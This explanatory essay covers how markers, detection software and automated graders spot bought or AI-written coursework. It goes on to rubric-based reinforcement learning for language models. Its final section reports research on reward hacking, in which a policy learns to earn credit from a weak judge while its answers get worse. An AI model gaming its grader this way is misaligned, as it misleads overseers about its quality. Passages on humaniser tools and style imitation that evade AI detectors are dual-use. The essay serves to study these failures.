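Suppose trained markers go through 1,000 assignments, of which 5% come from essay mills. They catch 41 of the 50 bought assignments (82%), but they also flag about 124 of the 950 genuine ones (13%). Only 41 of the 165 flags are correct, or about 25%. The same calculation gives the chance that a flag is right for other shares of bought work:

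| Share of work that is bought | Pilot markers (untrained) | Larger study, before workshop | Larger study, after workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | 59% | 73% |
| 15% | 73% | 38% | 53% |
| 5% | 45% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% | 14% | 3% | 6% |

The pilot markers missed far more bought essays than the trained markers did, but their flags were more often right because they rarely suspected honest students. When most students are honest, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If 5% of essays were bought and the trained markers had caught every one, only 29% of their flags would have been right. If they had instead matched the pilot's 96% specificity, 52% would have been right.

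It is hard to say which row of the table is realistic. Dawson, in *The prevention of contract cheating in an online environment*, cites a large Australian survey in which about 6% of university students admitted to contract cheating. In self-report studies since 2014, the figure is nearer 16%. These figures may be too low, since some cheats presumably don't admit it. But they count students rather than assignments, and a student who has cheated once has probably written most of their assignments themselves.

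Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which means cheating must be more likely than not. Based on the trained markers' figures, a marker's flag alone would meet this standard only if more than about 14% of submitted work was bought. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith therefore treat a marker's suspicion as a reason to investigate, for instance by interviewing the student, not as proof.

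### What gave the bought work away?

The researchers had sent the essay mills everything a student would have had, including the marking criteria, but the ghostwriters often failed to meet those criteria. Markers in the pilot most often complained that work did not address the key questions, was badly structured, left out sections such as tables, or lacked psychological theory (Times Higher Education, *‘Undetectable’ ghostwriters rumbled by markers*, 2017). *How to detect contract cheating* (Sutherland-Smith, Dawson and Dullaghan, 2018) mentions an assignment that asked for psychological theory on development, but the essay mills supplied medical theory. Bought work also tended to omit the main theorists covered in the course.

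A more careful ghostwriter could easily add a missing table, but someone who was never in the class would find it harder to know which theorists the lecturer emphasised, and the marking criteria may not name them. Missing course theory is therefore likely to remain a useful sign of ghostwriting for longer than a missing table, at least when the ghostwriter has seen only the assignment sheet.

Dawson and Sutherland-Smith decided not to publish the lists of warning signs from their workshops. The lists differed across subjects more than they agreed, and the researchers had too little evidence about which signs worked. They also feared that essay mills would use the lists to improve their product. They were not entirely consistent about this, since in the same year they publicly advised markers to look for missing tables and course theory. But they did publish the workshop's agenda, which is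 probably more useful to share. Markers elsewhere can use it to draw up lists from their own difficult cases, and essay mills learn almost nothing from it.

Markers can also compare an assignment with the student's earlier work. *Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen, 2019) tested an early version of a Turnitin tool that makes this comparison. Twenty-four markers judged 20 assignments each and could change their minds after reading the tool's reports. The share of bought work they caught rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant change in false alarms. Some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. The method also needs earlier work that the student wrote themselves, and it may cast suspicion on a student whose writing has improved.

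### Coursework written by AI

Students no longer have to pay £250 and wait a fortnight for a custom essay, because AI can write one. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) used invented student accounts to submit 63 answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading in summer 2023. The answers were unedited output from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, flagged four answers and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. On average, the AI answers scored about half a degree class higher than those of real students.

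This is better evidence about unwarned markers than Lines or Medway and colleagues provide. The Reading markers were grading real exams and had a normal procedure for reporting misconduct. Their guidance told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true or used material the course had not taught. Nearly all of them knew that students might use AI to cheat. This general awareness seems to help markers detect such work much less than an instruction to decide whether each script is genuine.

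*Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments* (Hardie, Lowe and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training helps markers spot AI. Mellor, in *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds*, reports that 43 markers graded almost 1,000 scripts and flagged those they suspected. After training, they caught more AI answers but also wrongly flagged more students' own work. The supposed hallmarks of AI text included superficial answers that strayed from the question, which are also common in weaker students' work. The Deakin workshop may have avoided this problem because its markers had to discuss genuine assignments that they had wrongly suspected. The Open University, which ran the later study, planned only a simple online course. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the results.

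Experience with language models seems to make people much better at recognising AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to sort 60 articles, half by professional writers and half by GPT-4o. Four people who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones. This was little better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. Five people who often used such models for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%, without any training. These five then judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

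The group had only five people, and Russell and colleagues chose four of them for their resemblance to the first, who had done exceptionally well. Students' prose may also be harder to tell from AI text than professional journalism is. Some of the five readers' methods stopped working when the model changed. One reader caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, because they relied too much on signs of informality. Another looked for words that AI overuses but did not know which words were typical of Claude, Anthropic's model, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round with Claude's.

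Professional application readers fall between these extremes. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five admissions officers at an American master's programme rate how likely it was that AI had written each essay. Given a random AI essay and a random human essay, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. They also gave lower quality marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and for whether AI had written them. A marker's guess about authorship may therefore affect the grade even if nobody makes an accusation.

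Isley and colleagues also found that the base rate can be much higher for AI than for essay mills. In the 2025 admissions cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably mainly AI-written, although the programme forbade it. In the previous two cycles, applicants who used AI did so for an average of 2.3 of their five essays. If that held in 2025, about a quarter of the essays were AI-written, close to the 30% in the Deakin trials. A flag is much more likely to be right at that rate than when only 5% of students cheat.

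### Detection software

Early detectors of AI text were notorious for flagging human writing. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers of English. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 12%, so the detectors were less likely to flag the essays after AI had changed them.

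The leading detectors are now much better. GPTZero, which Isley and colleagues used, flagged virtually none of the applications from before ChatGPT and was no more likely to wrongly flag international applicants than others. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a 2025 comparison, found false-positive rates below 1% for three commercial detectors, according to Chicago Booth. The research organisation Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of the same three on 495 human-written passages from before 2022. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, most of them fiction.

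Epoch AI found that the detectors missed at most 1% of AI text when the model had received only a simple prompt. When the model had first read five passages by an author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of its text, and about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing.

A detector's low false-alarm rate makes a large difference when cheating is rare. Finding no false alarms in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 0.6%. Even at that rate, if 5% of assignments were AI-written and a detector caught 90% of them, about 89% of its flags would be correct. If 5% of essays were bought, only 25% of the trained markers' flags would be correct. But Epoch AI's passages came from well-known writers and scientists, so students' work might produce more false alarms. The detectors also wouldn't catch essays that an essay mill's ghostwriters wrote without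 AI.

A detector can correctly flag AI text and still be unfair to the student, because it responds to the wording and not to whose ideas the text contains. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model polish 642 published abstracts. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013–15, but between 38% and 80% of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the period. When the researchers ran the AI text through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, more than 96% escaped. They conclude that a student who openly uses AI to tidy up an essay runs a greater risk than one who sets out to cheat. Their example of light editing was fairly heavy, since they asked the model to rewrite the prose and not just correct the grammar, and some universities would forbid that, but a teacher still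 could not tell from either detector's score who had done the thinking.

### Can markers who spot cheating also spot a lack of understanding?

These researchers tested whether markers could identify the author, and none of them measured what any student understood. Their results therefore don't show that trained markers can tell understanding from imitation. A student can understand a topic and still hand in someone else's work, as the boy who understood the seasons did when he handed in his sister's homework. A student can also write an empty essay alone, and in these trials a marker who flagged that essay would have been counted as wrong.

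Some of the false alarms in the Open University study might count as successes in a test of understanding. Markers who flagged a student's superficial, wandering answer were wrong about who wrote it, but may have been right that the writer had not grasped the topic. The warning signs also differ in whether they are evidence of understanding. A stranger's name in a document's file properties is good evidence that someone else wrote it, but not of what the student knows. If a theory is missing, the writer could be an outsider or a student who did not follow the course.

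Some of the practical lessons apply to both problems. If markers who know about AI cheating overlook nearly all of it until someone asks them to look, markers who only tick off a rubric may well overlook empty answers too. Asking them to judge whether the writer understands the topic would take little effort. Feedback on difficult cases is harder to arrange, because no record proves that a writer did not understand their own essay. Researchers would first have to test the writers another way, such as with a transfer task, and any errors in that test would mislead the markers they trained.

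A lack of understanding is often much more common than cheating, so markers who were equally accurate at spotting both would be right more often when they suspected a lack of understanding. Nobody has shown that markers can spot it as accurately as the trained markers spotted bought work, but if they could, and half a class did not understand the topic, their suspicions would be right 86% of the time.

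Language models also make it easier to imitate any published list of signs. If markers are known to look for the course's own theorists, an essay mill has to find out who those theorists are, whereas a student can give a language model the lecture slides.

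## Can automated graders be fooled by empty prose?

Unlike the markers in these trials, the software that testing companies used for decades to score essays could not read them, and its developers said so from the start. Ellis Page, who pioneered automated scoring, called the qualities he wanted to measure "trins", short for intrinsic variables, and their proxies "proxes". He had no way to measure the trins, so he looked for proxes that together predicted teachers' marks.

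### Predicting the marker

Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* reports a trial with 272 essays by American school students, each marked by at least four teachers. A computer measured 30 features of each essay. Longer words went with higher marks (a correlation of 0.51), as did more commas (0.34) and longer essays (0.32), while common words went with lower marks (−0.48). Together the 30 features predicted the teachers' marks with a correlation of 0.71. In a table headed "Which One is the Computer?", Page also compared the computer's marks for 138 essays with those of four teachers. The correlations between pairs of these five sets of marks ranged from 0.44 to 0.61.

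Most of the program's 30 counts did not depend on word order, so shuffling an essay's sentences would not have changed them. Yet when teachers marked 256 essays for organisation, the 30 counts predicted their marks with a correlation of 0.62. Students who organise an essay well evidently also tend to write in ways that show up in such counts.

The testing company ETS has used its own program, e-rater, since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two measure how rare the essay's words are and their average length in letters. Another two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the same topic that received each mark. For the last two, organisation and development, the software labels passages as a thesis, main point, supporting idea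 or conclusion. Organisation depends on how closely these passages match a standard five-paragraph essay, and development depends on the passages' average length.

The score is a weighted sum:

score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

Here each z is the number of standard deviations by which the essay exceeds the average on one feature, and each w is that feature's weight. ETS staff can set the weights by judgement or use linear regression to find the weights that bring the predictions closest to human marks. They then choose a and b so that the scores have the same average and spread as a human marker's.

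Organisation and development carried the most weight, and the two measures of topic vocabulary together carried about 15%. Attali and Burstein tried to make the features fairly independent of essay length, but the two heaviest still depend on it. Organisation reflects the number of expected passages and development reflects their average length, and multiplying that number by that average gives roughly the length of the essay. A writer can therefore raise both features by adding the expected passages and making each one longer.

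The method works well on honest essays. Almost 2,000 school students in Attali and Burstein's data wrote two essays each, and their two e-rater scores correlated at 0.59. The correlation was about the same (0.58) when each essay's score was the average of two human markers' scores, so the program was measuring something stable about the writers. But agreement with human markers is weak evidence of what it was measuring. Attali and Burstein point out that a program that looked only at essay length would agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with one another, yet would clearly not be valid.

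### When writers aim at the features

Regression identifies features that usually accompany a good mark when writers are not trying to influence those features. Suppose word length correlates with quality at 0.5, roughly as in Page's essays, and a program scores essays on word length alone. An essay one standard deviation above average in word length then gets a predicted mark half a standard deviation above average. This prediction is reasonable provided the long words come from good writers.

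Suppose a random half of the writers swap in longer words, raising their average word length by two standard deviations without affecting quality. The program still uses the old weight, so each of them gains one standard deviation in predicted mark. The variance of word length doubles, and the added variance is unrelated to quality, so the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Retraining the program on the new essays would reduce the weight on word length. It would also penalise good writers who had swapped nothing, because their long words would now count for less.

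In an early test of ETS's automated grader, e-rater, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited people to write essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. The 27 writers included linguistics professors, students and ETS's own assessment specialists, and they received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. Two trained readers marked the 63 essays without knowing what each writer had intended. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes a summary of the results.

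The writers found it much easier to push a score up than down. They expected 30 essays to score too high and were right about 26. They expected 24 to score too low and were right about only 10. Some scores were off by just half a point on a six-point scale, which could easily be chance. If only differences of at least a full point count, the writers succeeded in inflating 20 of the 30 scores and deflating 6 of the 24.

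The most successful way to inflate a score was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Rambling and faulty logic also scored well if the writer included relevant words and complex sentences. According to NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the American association of English teachers, essays that scored too low had subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions. This may be why deflating a score was harder, since a capable writer has to work to produce a good essay without the features good essays usually have.

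The experiment also shows that e-rater was much less accurate when writers tried to trick it. In a study of ordinary essays from the same period, which Wendler and Bridgeman also summarise, e-rater came within a point of human markers 93% of the time. That fell to 65% on the trick essays, while the two human readers still came within a point of each other 92% of the time. ETS responded by adding filters for repetitive and off-topic essays.

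Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, studied a trick that a student might manage in an exam, memorising a list of impressive synonyms. According to the summary in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), the team automatically replaced up to 5% of the words in essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, with longer, rarer ones. Between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change.

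Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. The objection is fair, but ten words may be about as many as a nervous student could swap without writing nonsense. The weights also help explain the result. In the 2006 version, vocabulary and word length each made up less than a tenth of the total weight on average, so changing a few words could not change the score much. A large gain required changing many features at once.

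### The BABEL generator

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, wrote the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL) to fool automated graders. They met weekly and built it in four weeks, largely from the features that Attali and Burstein had published. A user enters one to three keywords, and the program returns an essay of about 500 words.

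The team has not described BABEL's code in detail, but Cahill and colleagues report that it builds on the Dada Engine, which produces random text from a grammar, meaning a set of sentence patterns with slots for particular kinds of word. BABEL fills the slots with the keywords, words related to them, and long, rare words. The patterns are easy to spot when several essays are side by side. Essays on holidays, careers and education all contain a sentence in which something "has not, and in all likelihood never will be" something else. The essay on holidays also includes the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

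Perelman submitted the essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, where e-rater alone gave the scores. To get longer essays, he generated two from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, lists the score and length of each of the 38 essays that received a mark. None scored below 4, and 16 received the maximum of 6. Grouping them by length gives this:

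| Length of nonsense essay | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481–558 words | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 621–858 words | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 896–998 words | 0 | 12 | 16 |

Students with more to say write more, so it is hard to tell how much of the higher score for a long student essay is deserved. BABEL essays are meaningless at any length, so the table comes close to isolating the effect of length. Essays of over 900 words scored between one and two points higher than essays of about 500. Length does not explain the whole score, since even the shortest essays got a 4, which must have come from their vocabulary, transitions and clean spelling. A 39th essay, of 1,071 words, received a zero with a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

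Perelman received feedback from the website that top-scoring nonsense "articulates a clear and insightful position". This was presumably a stock description of a top essay, but it shows that such comments may have little to do with the text.

BABEL also got high scores from three other scoring programs. Perelman could not test a fifth, Pearson's, because an executive there refused him access, saying that Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". His results apply only to essays marked by software alone. In the real GRE, at least one trained person also marked each essay, and ETS called in another if the person and e-rater disagreed. The first human reader would probably have caught anyone who had memorised a BABEL essay.

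### Catching the generator

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, confirmed the problem on a much larger scale. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 real examination questions, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A newer version with a measure of coherence gave somewhat lower scores on several tasks, but the same scores on a task in which candidates summarise and compare two sources.

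They then trained a classifier to separate BABEL essays from students' essays with similar scores. It used the same features as e-rater, but e-rater combines them in a weighted sum, which gives more credit for rarer words without limit. The classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, and a decision tree can learn to count words beyond a certain rarity against an essay. BABEL's vocabulary was so extreme that its sophistication scores did not overlap with those of the students' essays on any of the five tasks. On essays it had not seen in training, the classifier correctly identified all 21,851 BABEL essays and all 19,409 genuine ones.

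False alarms were also very rare. Cahill and colleagues ran the classifier on 434,656 essays from real examinations, and their table shows that it flagged 90 across five tasks, or about one essay in 4,800. Their abstract reports 76, which is the number for a single task. Human markers had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable or given them a zero, and had given 31 the lowest mark above zero and one a 2. An essay that Cahill and colleagues reprint, about flatworms without "characteristic predators", reads as if someone had taken a sound summary and swapped in synonyms, such as "characteristic" for "natural".

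Perelman replies that the classifier solves a problem that does not exist, because no candidate can run BABEL in an exam room. Coaching companies can still teach students to pad their essays and memorise long words, and the classifier will almost certainly miss those students. The scoring formula did not improve much either. Perelman reads ETS's charts as showing that the newer e-rater still gave a 5 to about three-quarters of the nonsense essays for trainee teachers, and to nearly all of those for the task with two sources.

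Perelman is right about what the classifier detects. Its perfect result was on essays from the same generator that produced its training examples. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that students are unlikely to write such text and that essays with only some nonsense would be harder to catch. Sending flagged essays to a human reader is sensible, but a coached essay that the classifier misses still gets the same inflated score.

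The harm from coaching is probably much smaller than BABEL suggests. Perelman tested no coached students, and swapping a few rare words into an essay seldom changed its score. Even the gap in essays from mainland China, which ETS attributed partly to memorised passages, was a little over half a point, while BABEL gained around four points. BABEL's scores are strong evidence that e-rater did not measure meaning, but weak evidence of how many students profited from coaching.

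Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general check of how closely an essay's words are related. It represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, learned from a large collection of news articles so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. It then averages the similarity over all pairs of words in the essay. On four tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only as cohesive as the least cohesive student essays. On the task with two sources, the scores of BABEL and student essays overlapped considerably.

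This would stop more kinds of nonsense than the classifier does, but it would not test understanding. A pupil who writes that longer days make the sunlight steeper has used related words but got the causes wrong.

### Language models as graders

With a model judge, the developer gives a language model the question, the rubric and the answer, and asks for a mark, sometimes after further training on marked examples. Nobody has to choose ten countable features in advance, and the model can use whatever it has learned about the subject. If it has learned why there are seasons, it can mark down the sentence about steeper sunlight, which e-rater could not do.

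Several of the old tricks seem to have stopped working. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scoring system that uses a language model. Padding did little to raise an answer's score, and repeating text, the most effective trick in 2001, usually lowered it. The system also tolerated spelling mistakes and penalised off-topic answers. But this was only one system, and susceptibility can vary a great deal between systems. Answers without content have sometimes scored well since BABEL. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, found that programs for scoring the content of short answers were surprisingly vulnerable to meaningless input. Language models have not entirely removed the problem, and training another model to score well with such a grader searches for weaknesses far more thoroughly than any coaching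 school could.

The effect of length on scores is harder to assess. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared scores with word counts in a large set of student essays. Human marks correlated with length at 0.71, and marks from Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, at 0.47. The paper suggests that the model followed the rubric's content criteria while people confused length with quality. That may be right, but longer essays are often better, and a model that marked partly at random would also show a weaker correlation with length. In another set of essays, the model's scores followed length slightly more closely than the human marks did. Walsh and Ivan's padding test is better evidence because it increased length without adding content.

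The same paper found that the models' main bias was marking too strictly, enough to disadvantage students substantially without a correction. This is a serious fault if nobody checks the grader, but a minor one if an examiner compares a sample of its marks with human marks and adds the difference back.

### How well do they agree with people?

Researchers usually report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two markers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, prefers kappa to correlation because two markers can give very different marks and still correlate highly, or even perfectly if one always gives two points fewer than the other.

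Model judges can now do well on this measure. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), two people and nine language models rated online posts for signs of AI misbehaviour. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70, while Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, agreed with their consensus at 0.77. The model was about as good as another human rater, because a consensus is easier to match than one person's opinion, since some individual quirks cancel out. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a third person as reliable as the first two would agree with their average at about 0.76. The other eight models did worse, and only three of them reached 0.61, the start of what researchers call substantial agreement.

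Those results are for posts and may not carry over to student work. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, so a university cannot assume that another's figures apply to it. The research on short answers is also narrow. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools 890 measurements of agreement between language models and human markers, all from the same ten questions for children.

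In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of setting up a model judge, using expert marks as the standard. The material included student essays and answers about biology. Giving the model a single rubric worked best. It cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the marking scale compared with simpler existing graders. In several cases it did at least as well as a small group of non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

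Results were consistently worse when the model judged each rubric criterion separately. This fits Sadler's doubts about lists of separate criteria, but it isn't evidence against written rubrics, because the best method still used one.

Agreement with human marks can show that an automated grader recognises understanding only if the human marks reflect understanding. If a teacher gives Asha and Tom full marks for the same four points, an automated grader that also gives them both full marks agrees perfectly with the teacher, whether or not both students understand the points. Attali and Burstein's 2006 remark about essay length also applies to language models. Researchers learn more by altering one feature of an answer, keeping its content the same, and checking whether the mark changes.

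### The same content in different words

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) added grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to essays, mathematics answers and programming answers, and had two open models, LLaMA and Qwen, mark each version out of ten. Informal language lowered essay marks by 1.90 points with LLaMA and 1.20 with Qwen, while grammatical errors lowered them by 0.60 and 0.30. In mathematics and programming, the only statistically significant effect was from non-native phrasing in mathematics answers marked by Qwen.

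The paper stresses that LLaMA's penalty for informality was more than four standard deviations, an effect size rarely seen in research on behaviour. The penalty was 1.90 marks out of ten, so the standard deviation was less than half a mark. The effect size is so large partly because the penalty varied so little. The loss in marks is the more useful figure because it could easily decide whether a student passes.

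Taking marks off for slang is a mistake when the mark is supposed to measure understanding, though some examiners would say an English essay ought to lose marks for it. This mistake is the counterpart of the one BABEL exploited, because penalizing a good explanation for casual wording gives a polished but empty one a relative advantage. The results for mathematics and programming are encouraging, perhaps because the judge can check those answers directly and relies less on how they sound. An explanation of the seasons falls between those subjects and an English essay, since it has a right answer but is written in prose. The experiment did not vary how confident an answer sounded, which students can easily change and which can mislead human judges as well.

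Of the old weaknesses in automated graders, sensitivity to wording has most clearly persisted. Students can no longer count on gaining marks by repeating a paragraph, but they may still gain them by wording the same idea more formally.

### Do a grader's reasons match its marks?

A model judge can also explain its mark, but reading the explanation helps an examiner catch this kind of bias only if it reflects how the judge reached the mark. Even human markers' explanations may not do this. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) examined 400 sets of marks and comments that ten tutors gave to 100 stories by secondary school students. The tutors scored ten criteria and highlighted passages as evidence. Talsania and colleagues then tried to reconstruct each total mark from these parts. Removing the criteria scores changed the reconstructed mark a great deal, while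 removing the highlighted passages hardly changed it. They conclude that tutors may decide on a mark first and then choose passages to justify it.

Tutors may well do this, but the experiment is poor evidence for it. The total was the sum of the ten scores, so removing some of them was bound to change it. For each criterion, the formula takes the tutor's score once for every highlighted passage and averages these identical scores. Removing one of several passages therefore cannot change the result, however much that passage influenced the tutor.

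A better test would be to change the essay itself. If a grader says an essay lost two marks for a weak conclusion, a researcher can write a stronger conclusion and have the essay marked again. If the mark stays the same, but rises when the researcher replaces the slang, the stated reason was wrong. This is hard with a tutor, who will remember the first version, but a model can mark each version in a separate session with no memory of the other.

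## What does a language model learn when a rubric is its reward?

A language model in training gets far more attempts at pleasing a grader than any student does. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard run in which a judge marks about a million answers to 12,519 medical prompts. The model in training, called the policy, gets better at whatever earns marks, which may or may not include understanding medicine better.

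### From marks to training

Rubric-based reinforcement learning starts from a large set of prompts, each with its own rubric. One step of training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16.
2. A model judge decides, for each answer, whether it meets each criterion (1) or not (0).
3. A program combines these verdicts into one score between 0 and 1.
4. The training algorithm makes answers that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

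Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the score like this:

score = [sum of w × g over desirable features + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over undesirable features] / sum of all |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something the answer should avoid, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the description fits. Suppose a rubric on the seasons gives 3 points each for the tilt and for steeper summer sunlight, 2 points for longer summer days, and −2 for blaming Earth's distance from the Sun. Four answers might score as follows:

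| Answer | Tilt (+3) | Steeper sunlight (+3) | Longer days (+2) | Blames distance (−2) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 1.0 | +1.18 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.8 | +0.39 |
| D | yes | no | no | yes | 0.3 | −1.57 |

The advantage is the answer's score minus the group's average (0.7), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.255). Training pushes the policy toward answers with a positive advantage. In this group, it would make answer C more likely even though C gives a false cause, and it would not reinforce answer B, which is incomplete but entirely correct.

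Developers do not need a judge when a program can check the answer, as with a number or with code that must pass tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) formalizes this as a special case, a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer matches the known one. No program can check medical advice or an explanation of a research field in this way. For such answers, rubrics seem to work better than having a judge give a single overall grade. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues trained the same small model both ways, and human-written rubrics gave better results on all nine of their measures (*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, 2025).

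### When the judge makes mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI wanted to know how much of a policy's rising score reflects better answers. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it separately on medical and science prompts, running the training twice for each subject with otherwise identical settings, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

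A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the policy's answers with the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training. On the original model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these that all three panel judges reject, counted by weight:

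exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

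The level of this rate is hard to interpret because a fallible judge credits some criteria by mistake even if the policy has learned nothing, and those mistakes are counted among the newly credited criteria. The rise in the rate is more informative, though part of it could come from the policy running out of real improvements to make.

Other measurements strengthen the case for reward hacking. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. So training with the weak judge improved the policy at first, and the damage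 came from training too long.

The panel makes mistakes too. On a separate set of answers marked by medical experts, the panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, compared with 80.2 for the strong judge and 76.3 for the weak judge, on a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails (macro-F1). The panel was only a little closer to the experts than the weak judge was, and some of the criteria it rejected were probably met. But those answers came from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained for hundreds of steps on what the weak judge would accept.

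Across all four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. They fall into three types of similar size, which the seasons can illustrate:

- **Partly met compound criteria (36%).** The rubric requires the answer to mention both steeper sunlight and longer days. The judge gives the mark to an answer that mentions only longer days.
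- **Implied content credited as stated (35%).** The rubric requires the answer to state that Australia has summer in December. The answer says that the southern half of the planet leans toward the Sun in December, and the judge supplies the rest.
- **A topical match credited as the precise claim (29%).** The rubric requires the answer to state that the noon Sun is higher in summer. The judge accepts that the Sun's position in the sky changes during the year.

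A kind teacher might also supply the missing inference about Australia. But Tom could have memorised the sentence about the southern half without being able to draw that inference, so if a judge draws it for him, the teacher won't find out whether he can.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mix reflects basic limits of checking answers against rubrics. It may also reflect their method, since all the rubrics came from one collection, RubricHub, and the same two language models described and sorted every case.

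### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A strong judge removes most of these mistakes, but it still applies the rubric it receives. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore took the policy trained in the medical run that used the strong judge and compared it with the original model on 500 prompts. The panel judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

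Without the rubric, the judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The prompt for the judges without the rubric listed conciseness as a quality to rate. The judges were also told to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Some of their preference for the original model must come from these instructions, which are sensible for medical advice. A prompt that stressed thoroughness might have produced a smaller reversal.

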